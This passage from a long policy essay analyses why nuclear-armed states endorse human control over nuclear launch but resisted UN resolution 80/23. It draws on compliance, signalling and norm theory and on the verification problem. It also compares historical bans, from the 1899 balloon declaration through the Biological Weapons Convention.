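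China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani. China was more explicit about transparency when it explained its votes on a Japanese disarmament text the day before the committee's vote. It said that countries have nuclear forces of different sizes, follow different policies and face different threats, so states should not set a uniform standard for transparency, and each should take such measures voluntarily. Mexico had largely addressed that concern by making its reporting request voluntary. But when a voluntary request is repeated every autumn, other governments can still point out which states haven't answered.

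Israel and North Korea did not explain their votes on this resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a doctrine for them. Speaking about other texts, North Korea told the committee that no resolution should put its right to nuclear weapons up for discussion.

### What happened in 2026

The resolution's third paragraph invited treaty meetings to take up the issue, and the first big opportunity was the NPT review conference that spring. All five recognised nuclear powers belong to the treaty, so the objection to the forum was weaker there than in the General Assembly. The conference still did not produce an agreed sentence on AI and nuclear weapons.

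The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February, had not widened support either. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, compared with about 60 that endorsed the one in Seoul. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles Reuters listed covered human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training, and none was specific to nuclear weapons. Spain, the host, had abstained on resolution 80/23.

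In June the companion resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva, the first UN gathering of its kind on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion was about conventional warfare, though many participants stressed that humans must make decisions on nuclear use. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information sharing and voluntary pledges. The United States did not attend, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states spend the following months working out what the Assembly should do next.

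Resolution 80/23 had reserved a place on the Assembly's autumn agenda, which allowed Mexico to reintroduce its text but did not require it to. On 3 November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, told reporters in Madrid that his country was leading an initiative to ensure that AI never decides on the use of weapons of mass destruction, a category that also includes chemical and biological weapons. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reports his remarks but mentions no new draft or vote. The 2025 roll call is still the best evidence of where the nuclear-armed states stand.

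In April, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, described the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Those limits changed little over the rest of the year.

### Two readings of the votes

One reading is that the nuclear-armed states accept human control only as long as it requires nothing of them. When the Assembly asked for published doctrine and working procedures, all nine declined, and five of them also voted against keeping the subject on the agenda. Russia says it would rather discuss the matter among nuclear powers, but those powers have made little use of other forums. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 did not mention AI, and the five recognised powers have never issued a joint statement on human control.

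This reading does not easily explain several of the votes. The 29 NATO members that abstained had no launch systems to protect. The United States and Russia restated the principle in detail six or seven months after voting against the resolution, which governments trying to escape it would be unlikely to do. The American, British and French governments had already done much of what the second paragraph urged, by publishing policies that affirm human control. And because the reporting was voluntary and allowed for secrecy, the resolution would have required very little of them.

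The second reading is that the nuclear states opposed the forum and the drafting. This explains the allied abstentions, Pakistan's split vote, and why India and the Western states repeated the pledge while rejecting the text. It also fits Russia's complaints about definitions, which several friendlier governments shared. It doesn't explain why the Western powers voted against a text that other countries supported despite the same complaint, or why none of them asked for a separate vote on the first paragraph in order to endorse it.

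Mennesson and Harjani argue that even a resolution without legal force can create expectations about how nuclear powers should behave, and that the four recognised nuclear powers that voted against this one wanted to prevent that. On that view, the word "operationalizing" and the place on the agenda mattered more than the demand for human control, because they would let other governments ask each year what had changed. This seems the most likely explanation for the American, British, French and Russian votes, though officials have not given it as their reason.

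The votes therefore suggest that the nuclear powers want to define human control for themselves and don't want to prove to outsiders that they maintain it. They are poor evidence that any of these governments wants a machine to launch its weapons. A resolution containing only the Xi–Biden sentence, with no request for doctrine or reports and no further debate, would better test whether they object to human control itself. If they rejected that as well, the additional provisions could not explain their opposition.

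## Whether a promise that costs nothing can change behaviour

The nuclear powers will state the principle of human control, but they have resisted proposals that they demonstrate it. An older argument about international agreements bears on what the statement is worth by itself. States keep most of their agreements, although hardly anyone punishes violations. In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists took this as good news. They concluded that states break treaties mostly because the wording is vague, their officials lack the capacity to comply or the economy has changed, and that technical help and open discussion would do more good than sanctions.

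In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with treaties but disputed the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States choose which treaties to sign. If they choose undemanding ones, they will comply without enforcement, and their good record won't show how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

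### Easy music and easy treaties

Downs and his co-authors imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. Her district has cut them by 75 per cent and a rival district has not. She attends fifteen concerts in each, finds few wrong notes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, from Mahler to Haydn.

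For treaties, the counterpart of musical difficulty is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, was shallow by this measure. It froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had begun. The second agreement, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The pledge on human control is shallower still, because as far as outsiders know, no government had to cancel anything to make it.

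A simple model of tariffs shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Both gain if both comply, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the other's only remedy is to raise its own tariffs again for a while. In this model, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A threat to punish forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

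The pledge needs no threat of punishment while nobody wants to break it, but a rule limiting something that several governments want, such as AI in early warning, would need one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that arms control has no outside enforcer, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Reciprocity works for tariffs but is poorly suited to nuclear launch. If Russia automated its launch orders, the United States would be unlikely to punish it by automating its own, because Americans would then face the risk of two faulty machines instead of one.

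This is a strong argument against citing the seven states' good behaviour as proof that the pledge works, but it doesn't show that the pledge is useless. Downs and colleagues say that nothing is wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, and they criticise people who treat them as a model for harder ones. Under their definition, an agreement can also become deeper over time, because depth depends on what a state would otherwise have done, and that can change. If a government in 2035 would build an automated launch system were it not for its promise, the promise will have become demanding even though its wording is unchanged.

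### What rivals can learn from free words

A promise might also help a government worried about Russian or Chinese automation judge which states can be trusted not to attempt it. But a state that secretly plans to automate can make the promise as easily as one that doesn't.

Political scientists therefore look for a costly signal, an act whose consequences would deter a state with other intentions. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs, which means incurring them immediately, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking.

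In a hypothetical world of 100 nuclear-armed states, 80 would never automate launch and 20 would do so if it suited them. An outsider who can't tell them apart would estimate an 80 per cent chance that any one state never would. If promising not to automate launch requires no sacrifice, all 100 states can make the promise. The outsider's estimate then stays at 80 per cent, because the promise doesn't distinguish the two groups.

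Next, suppose someone proposes an intrusive inspection of launch systems. Of the 80 states that would never automate, and so have nothing to hide, 90 per cent accept, which makes 72. Of the other 20, 10 per cent accept, perhaps because they expect to fool the inspectors, which makes 2. So 72 of the 74 states that accept, or about 97 per cent, would never automate. Of the 26 that refuse, 8 would never automate, so the estimate for them falls to about 31 per cent.

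| What the outsider sees | Harmless states that do this | Other states that do this | Estimate that the state would never automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 80% |
| The state makes the promise | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| The state accepts the inspection | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 97% |
| The state refuses the inspection | 8 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 31% |

A small cost may not be enough to make a promise credible. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) extended Fearon's two mechanisms to four, according to whether the sender pays now or later and whether the payment depends on what the sender does next. In experiments on three of them, including both of Fearon's, a signal was more credible than a free one only when its cost was high. The exception was a cost that the sender pays at once but can recover by keeping its word. A government that spent heavily on command posts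 designed around human crews would be in roughly that position, since it would waste much of the money if it later removed the crews. Experiments can't reproduce relations between nuclear powers, but Quek's results give little reason to hope that another paragraph in a national report would convince a rival.

The example assumes that every state makes the promise, but some haven't. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even statements that require no sacrifice from an adversary can change what others believe about its intentions. His model gives a threatened state more choices than fighting or backing down, and outside the model he notes that states that sense hostility often build arms, seek new allies or strike first. A statement that provokes these reactions can therefore harm the state that makes it. A state that announced an interest in automated launch might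 face them, and so might one that conspicuously refused to rule it out.

Refusing to promise is more informative than agreeing, because a state with bad intentions will also promise in order to avoid the reaction to a refusal. China's two years of reluctance attracted more suspicion than its eventual acceptance removed. But refusal can also mislead. Israel's silence, for example, may reflect only its secrecy about having nuclear weapons.

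The pledge is therefore close to worthless as a signal. But a promise can bind the state that makes it without revealing anything about that state. Similarly, someone who tells all their friends they have quit smoking may not convince any of them, but may still find it harder to smoke in front of them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from binding, which scholars had often confused.

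### Free today, binding later

Let *t* be a government's temptation to automate nuclear launch, which is the advantage it sees in an automated system minus the danger of accidents and the leader's loss of control. Let *c* be the political damage it would suffer from breaking a promise not to automate. Without a promise, the government will automate whenever *t* is above zero, but a promise raises that threshold to *c*.

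| Temptation | Without the promise | With the promise | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* below zero | Doesn't automate | Doesn't automate | None |
| *t* between zero and *c* | Automates | Doesn't automate | Prevents automation |
| *t* above *c* | Automates | Automates | Fails |

Suppose *c* is 5, in arbitrary units, and *t* is −3 because the government thinks automation would be dangerous and nearly pointless. The promise has no effect, since the government wouldn't automate anyway. A rival then deploys missiles that cut the leader's time to decide from ten minutes to four, and *t* rises to 2. The promise now prevents a system that the government would otherwise build. If the rival also learns to track the government's missile submarines and *t* reaches 8, the promise fails because *t* exceeds *c*.

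If McGuire's judgement of the risks and benefits is right, *t* is probably well below zero for the United States. More reliable AI would raise *t* by making accidents seem less likely. Evidence that automated threats frighten opponents would also raise it, although Schwartz and Horowitz found little such evidence among British MPs. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes how AI combined with better sensors might one day locate submarines that now survive by hiding. Locating them would weaken the best argument against automated retaliation.

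The model should also include the chance of discovery, because a government suffers the penalty *c* only if somebody finds out that it broke its promise. If that chance is one in five, a penalty of 5 deters only as much as a certain penalty of 1. The promise therefore restrains automated threats, which a state has to announce, more than secret plans to retaliate. Loose wording also lowers *c*, since a government that can plausibly claim to have kept its promise may escape blame even after discovery.

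Domestic law could raise *c*. Section 1638 of the US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. An administration that wanted to automate would have to persuade Congress to change the law or explain why it was departing from it. Lawyers, budget officials and officers could also cite the law in arguments within the government.

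Allies could also make the promise harder to break. Countries that rely on American nuclear protection would have reason to object if a machine could start a war on their territory, and many of them endorsed human control in Seoul. Britain and France would face similar complaints from the rest of NATO. Russia has few allies whose objections would worry it, and China has no comparable group of states under its nuclear protection.

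Public expectation matters most where voters can remove a government. The political scientist Slantchev explains that scholars often argue open political competition makes democratic leaders' commitments more credible, because their opponents will attack them for going back on their word. But Quek describes recent research on whether costly signals work as mixed. Voters who favour human control in a poll may also forgive a president who abandons it during a crisis with China.

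The pledge does bind governments, but probably least where that is most needed. Domestic law, allied pressure and public opinion all make it harder to break. They are strongest in the United States, Britain and France, which have the least use for automated launch, and weakest in the states that might want it more. Kim Jong Un would face almost no pressure from any of the three to keep such a promise.

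### How norms spread

Norms can hold a government to its word, as law, allies and voters can. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe how in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. A state that breaks a norm meets disapproval or stigma, while one that follows it draws praise or, once everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes the life cycle of a norm in three stages. A norm emerges when committed people promote it and some governments adopt it. If a critical mass of states agrees, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly, which the article calls a cascade. In the last stage, states internalise the norm and stop treating it as a choice. Women's suffrage followed this path from a demand in a handful of countries to an international standard.

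Human control of nuclear launch doesn't fit the sequence neatly. Inside the Pentagon, the norm seems to have reached the last stage before the first had begun, since McGuire's colleagues in 2021 couldn't see why anyone would bother to state it. Internationally, support has spread from a few Western governments to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. This resembles a small cascade, but the states joined slowly and in their own words, and nobody can identify a moment after which holding out became difficult.

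Finnemore and Sikkink also offer a way to detect a norm before anyone obeys it reluctantly. Governments justify themselves when they depart from a norm, so their excuses are evidence that it exists. In their example, the United States explained why it needed to keep using landmines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had objected to landmines. By this test, human control has some force as a norm. When the United States, Britain and France voted against the UN's 2025 text, they repeated their pledge in the accompanying statement, presumably to avoid seeming to abandon it. General Shanahan's flat "No" in 2019 to the proposal for an American Dead Hand suggests that the same attitude existed before the pledge.

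A norm that officials took entirely for granted would not only raise *c* but also keep anyone from calculating *t*, because no one would ask for money to design the system. This is the strongest case for repeating an easy promise, but it depends on a forecast that officials will take the norm for granted. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2020) uses the ban on torture to examine what happens to norms after states internalise them, and argues that they can regress when they become obsolete, change or give way to others. "A human must decide" could become obsolete if governments came to believe that software judged warnings better than people did.

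### A shared sentence for rivals

The pledge may also be useful because China, Russia and the United States already accept some form of it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that cooperation may now be more likely on AI and nuclear weapons than on most other nuclear subjects. It says governments have found autonomous launch "relatively easy to disavow".

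A promise that is easy to make is useful at the start of a negotiation. In May 2024, according to TechSpot, Paul Dean of the State Department said that Washington would welcome a statement like its own from China and Russia. Once Xi Jinping had made one, an American diplomat could ask what China meant by "control" without first arguing that control was desirable. An article in War on the Rocks called the Xi–Biden statement "a valuable first step" but added that much work remained.

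A shared sentence would be especially helpful if fear were the main reason to automate. Suppose neither Washington nor Beijing wants an automated system, but each would build one if it believed the other was doing so. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a "trust dilemma" and considers it relatively common in arms races. Both governments are better off if both refrain, so they need reassurance more than punishment. A promise that requires no sacrifice can't provide much reassurance, as the example of the 100 states shows, but it gives officials a reason to meet and exchange assurances that do require sacrifice.

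Writing almost two years after Biden met Xi, Kimball (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, and complains that nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on putting it into practice. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book offers a little more hope. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*, rivals that have relied on informal understandings sometimes turn them into lightly monitored agreements when political change at home or abroad makes the future harder to predict. Biden and Xi made a loose pledge and the US presidency has since changed hands, so the starting conditions for such an agreement are at least present.

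### Reassurance about the wrong danger

Some specialists think the pledge could do harm. Saltini and Pan argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that such commitments create "a false sense of security". Governments have renounced machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, which few of them wanted, while adding AI to the systems leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way.

That second process has already begun. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that militaries already used AI in parts of nuclear command and control, mainly in early warning and signals processing, and would gradually add more. They worried more about software that supports a fast decision nobody can verify than about maintenance, logistics, or results that people had time to check. According to TechSpot, General Anthony Cotton, then head of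 US Strategic Command, said that growing threats and the volume of sensor data made AI necessary. In the same remarks, he promised to keep a human decision in the loop.

Keeping a human in the launch decision may add little protection, because people tend to defer to a computer's conclusions, a habit called automation bias. Saltini and Pan therefore propose judging a system by its risk of accidental launch instead of by whether a human is involved. States would agree on a maximum risk, such as one in 10 million a year, and check whether a system meets it using a method from nuclear power stations. Engineers start from a fault, list the safeguards that could stop it and multiply the chances that each one fails.

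Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI warning system falsely reports an attack once a year. Other sensors fail to correct the error one time in 1,000. Officers who check the original data miss it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning orders a launch one time in 100. The risk of a mistaken launch is then one in 10 million a year, which is the proposed limit. Now suppose the officers come to trust the software and miss half of its errors. The risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 200,000 a year, even though the number of humans in the loop is the same.

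The proposal's weak point is its numbers. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method struggles with human and organisational failings, which are what matter here. The safeguards might also fail together, since a crisis would affect the officers and the leader at the same time. Even so, unlike the pledge, the exercise would force a government to ask how often its officers actually overrule the machine.

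Other nuclear risks from AI lie outside command and control. Lin's example is an AI system authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war. If the satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. A human would still decide on every nuclear launch, but in much worse circumstances.

One of Lin's other examples is less convincing. He argues that an AI system combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the American false alarm of 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape would have imitated every sensor. But software connected directly to the satellites and radars might have detected sooner than the officers did that the real sensors showed nothing.

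Critics who say the pledge gives false reassurance are partly making a claim about psychology, and they haven't shown that anyone relaxed because of it. Specialists have written more about AI in early warning since 2022, often starting from the pledge. The objection is also stronger against the narrow Xi–Biden sentence than against the wider Western wording. But the critics can cite the 2025 vote, when the three Western powers were asked to show how human control works and responded by repeating that they supported it.

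### Promises that outsiders can't check

Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, and Lin argues that on-site inspectors would do little better. They would have to examine the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise what the code was for. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

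Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments can't simply solve this by letting inspectors in. In their model, one state may build weapons in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that the second state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If catching cheating requires revealing more than that, no level of inspection satisfies both sides and there is no agreement.

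Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction convinced outsiders that Iraq had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Nuclear command and control is close to the worst case for such a deal. Software is small, easy to change and hard to tell apart from civilian products, so inspectors would have to look very closely. They would then see how launch orders reach the forces and perhaps how to stop those orders. Coe and Vaynman contrast cyber weapons with warships, which are large and distinctive enough to limit without inspections.

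This also weakens the inspection in the example of the 100 states. Suppose that secrecy leads most harmless states to refuse, so that only 24 of the 80 accept, along with the same 2 of the other 20. Acceptance still raises the estimated chance that a state is harmless from 80 to 92 per cent. But the states that refuse now comprise 56 harmless ones and 18 others, so refusal lowers the estimate only to 76 per cent. Because so few states accept, the inspection does little to distinguish harmless states from the others.

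Seven states could agree on a rule that none of them can check because, as long as *t* stays below zero, each government keeps the pledge for its own reasons and doesn't need to watch the others. Coe and Vaynman leave this situation out of their model, which assumes that the first state would arm if there were no deal. If it wouldn't, they write, no deal is needed, and they set this aside as an "uninteresting case". If *t* rose above zero, their model would apply, and the pledge would need monitoring that the technology makes almost impossible.

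Verification may matter somewhat less here than it does for missiles. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal needs less monitoring when an undetected breach would change the balance of power less. A secret automated launch system wouldn't help Russia win a war or frighten anyone who didn't know about it. The United States could keep humans in control whether or not Russia did, and would lose little militarily if Russia deceived it. This answers part of the general case against limits on military AI, which *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes most uncompromisingly. But it offers no reassurance about accidents, because a faulty Russian system could kill just as many people if nobody knew it existed.

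The difficulty of checking also affects when states will agree to limits. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper last revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) argues that arms control mostly concerns existing weapons because states keep new technology secret. Secrecy stops rivals from copying the technology, but it also prevents each side from knowing how far the others have got. A state that is ahead sees no reason to accept limits until it discovers that others are catching up, and by then the technology is usually close to deployment or already in use. Only unusually far-sighted states, which suspect that their lead will be short, have much reason to agree in advance. Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* on a related obstacle, the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new.

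Automated launch avoided this problem because the leading states didn't want it. The sceptics' main complaint, that these states gave up nothing they wanted, is also the best reason to have made the promise early, since a government that had spent ten years and several billion dollars on such a system would be much less willing to give it up. By contrast, the United States wants AI for early warning, can't see exactly how far China has got with it, and has a strong incentive to wait before making any pledge about it. Canfil's theory suggests that states will be slow to extend the pledge from the launch decision to the systems that inform it.

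### Evidence that would favour either side

If no state automates nuclear launch for another ten years, that won't show whether the promise changes behaviour, because people who think it does and people who doubt it both expect that outcome while *t* is below zero. To test the promise, we would need a case where a government wants an automated launch system.

The best evidence for the pledge would be a record of officials who saw an advantage in automated launch but dropped the idea at least partly because their country had promised not to do it. Such records tend to appear decades later, in archives and memoirs. A scandal would provide a quicker test. If outsiders exposed an automated system and the government denied it, or insisted that a human was really in charge, that would suggest the promise had some force as a norm. If the country's parliament or allies then made the government dismantle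 the system, that would show that *c* was larger than *t*.

Sceptics would be right that the pledge doesn't change behaviour if a state that had made it automated its launch orders and faced no noticeable consequences. They would also have evidence if a government quietly left the pledge out of its next national report after a rival deployed faster missiles, since the promise would have disappeared just when keeping it became a disadvantage.

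Evidence of false reassurance could come sooner. Governments already face questions about how they check an AI system's warning before it reaches the leader. An answer that described who checks the warning, with what data and with what authority to overrule the machine, would suggest that the pledge had opened up discussion of the subject. Saltini and Pan's criticism will look increasingly justified if governments keep replying only that a human will always decide.

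## What happened to earlier bans on weapons states did not plan to use

No government has yet badly wanted to break the launch pledge, as some governments did with older bans. Diplomats agreed to those bans while the weapons were useless, unbuilt or unwelcome to the leading powers, and several of the weapons later became more attractive. Six such bans, made between 1899 and 2022, can be compared on four points: what states renounced, how much anyone wanted it at the time, what happened when it began to look useful, and whether stricter rules followed.

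Royse predicted this result in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928). After studying the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, Royse concluded that no power in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that conferences restricted weapons "in inverse proportion, more or less" to how well they worked.

### Bombs from balloons

Royse's best example is the July 1899 Hague declaration on balloons, which banned bombing from balloons and similar new craft for five years. It bound its members only in wars against each other, and only until a non-member joined the war.

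Hardly anyone wanted to use balloons as weapons, since a free balloon drifted with the wind and could carry only a few pounds. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) recounts that Austria sent explosive paper balloons against Venice in 1849, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrians. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, argued that bombs dropped from balloons might hit people who had nothing to do with the battle, which would bring no military advantage. Both objections depended on poor aim, so a balloon that could be steered would remove them. Crozier expected the technology to improve and proposed limiting the ban to five years. A French general, Mounier, agreed that better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war".

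The ban held for its five years. Russia and Japan, which had both joined it, fought each other in 1904 and 1905 without bombing from the air. But by the second Hague conference, in 1907, steerable airships had arrived and aeroplanes were developing fast. France, which had refused more money for Clément Ader's flying machine after a trial in 1897, was by then the leading air power and opposed renewing the ban.

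Twenty-seven of the 44 states at the conference accepted a new version of the ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among those that stayed out. Britain and the United States, which had almost no military aircraft, were the only great powers to ratify it. On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane, over Libya, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane*. Italy had not accepted the ban, so the bombing did not violate it.

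The new declaration did not apply in either world war because of its clause about non-members. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The lasting result of 1907 was a different rule, which forbade armies to bombard undefended towns by any means but did not ban the aircraft themselves.

The 1907 declaration was to run until a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force, and the United States and China are both parties. Ukraine, which is not a party, has recently sent balloons into Russia carrying explosives and, later, attack drones. The balloons appear to use satellite navigation to time the release of their load. For more than a century the United States had no reason to withdraw from the declaration, but Colonel Ted Richard, the American military lawyer who wrote the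 Lieber Institute's article, now recommends that it formally do so in order to use such weapons freely.

### Empty places: orbit and the seabed

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began as promises. In 1962 an American official announced that the United States had no plans to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and in September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister said his government was ready to agree on a ban. A month later the UN General Assembly adopted, without objection, a call for all states to refrain from putting such weapons in orbit. In 1967 the rule became law in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, whose members undertake "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons", as quoted in The Strategist's *A nuclear sword of Damocles in orbit*.

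The Outer Space Treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit required neither superpower to give up much. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given target only occasionally, and its operators might lose contact with it. A missile in a silo was cheaper and more accurate. But the Soviet Union did want a similar weapon, and the ban survived partly because its wording left room for it. The Soviet Union was developing a missile that would put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, where American radars did not provide coverage. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, disclosed the system in November 1967, a few weeks after the treaty took effect, and said it did not break the rule because the warhead would not make a full orbit. The Soviet Union kept these missiles in service until 1983.

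A harder test began in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. A White House spokesman said that Russia had not deployed the weapon and that it could not cause physical destruction on Earth (Axios, *Russia vetoes UN resolution denouncing use of nuclear weapons in space*, 2024). Vladimir Putin denied the allegation and said that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space (Axios, *UN debates space weapons as new details emerge on Russian nuclear satellite*, 2024). The Americans have not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge, but the motive is at least plausible. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, which might appeal to a country whose enemy depends on satellites more than it does. That motive was weaker in 1967, when few satellites were worth attacking.

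In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution (Kuramitsu 2024, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*). Russia argued that the resolution was redundant, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Let Those Without Sin Cast the First Stone*.

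That was not quite right, because the draft also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, as Sullivan (2024) pointed out in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Russia's Veto*. Article IV forbids only placing them in orbit. A Russian programme that stayed on the ground would therefore be legal under the treaty but contrary to the spirit of the draft. China and Russia had proposed an amendment to keep weapons of every kind out of space "for all time", according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, but the Council did not adopt it. Russia claimed to accept a rule, then voted against a more demanding version of it and argued for a different discussion, much as the nuclear powers did over UN resolution 80/23 the following year.

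The Seabed Treaty of 1971 has had a less eventful history. Its members promise not to put nuclear weapons, or structures for launching or storing them, on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. An arms race there was unlikely because both superpowers already had missile submarines, which can hide and move, while a launcher fixed to the seabed cannot move away once an enemy has found it. Richard Nixon nonetheless said in 1969 that such an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*.

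Moscow at first wanted to ban all military use of the seabed, including sensors that detect submarines, according to the encyclopaedia article *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. Washington relied on such sensors to follow Soviet submarines, so it insisted that the treaty ban only weapons of mass destruction, and Moscow eventually agreed. The treaty therefore banned only weapons that neither side wanted to put on the seabed, and Washington kept the sensors it used every day. This follows Royse's rule, as does the launch pledge, since no government has renounced AI in early warning.

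Members of the Seabed Treaty may observe one another's activities on the seabed beyond the 12-mile line. Apart from unconfirmed press reports of a Russian seabed missile, no public evidence suggests that a member has seriously tried to break the treaty, and nobody has needed to make it stricter.

### Germ weapons and a secret breach

The United States had an arsenal of biological weapons when Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. He promised to give up lethal biological agents and all other methods of biological warfare, restrict research to defence, and dispose of the existing stocks. He asked no other country for anything in return. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons he was giving up could kill on a huge scale.

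Nixon had other reasons to give up biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On that view, Nixon wanted to persuade those countries, misleadingly, that the weapons had little military use. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads benefits if others do without cheap weapons of mass destruction. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

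The Royal Navy had once reasoned the same way. In 1805 the inventor Robert Fulton blew up a brig off the English coast to show Prime Minister William Pitt what submarine warfare could do. Earl St Vincent called Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want", according to the introduction to Royse's book.

Nixon's promise quickly became law through the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same vat can grow a vaccine or a weapon, so whether its use is banned depends on the owner's intent. The convention did not provide for inspectors.

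The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it signed the treaty in the early 1970s, it began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme, hiding much of the work behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

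Moscow had therefore signed a promise at about the time it was preparing to break it, which shows why a promise that requires no sacrifice is uninformative. The American sacrifice achieved surprisingly little. The United States had destroyed its weapons, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to America, wrote that he had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. He had no way to check whether the renunciation was real.

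Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours arms control for military AI, but it likens the convention's verification problems to those of AI and concedes that agreements nobody can verify may offer limited security.

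### Lasers built to blind

Blinding lasers come closest to disproving Royse. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments there thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the campaign for a ban. By January 1995 a group of experts had written a draft, and the United States was the only country there to oppose any new treaty on these lasers.

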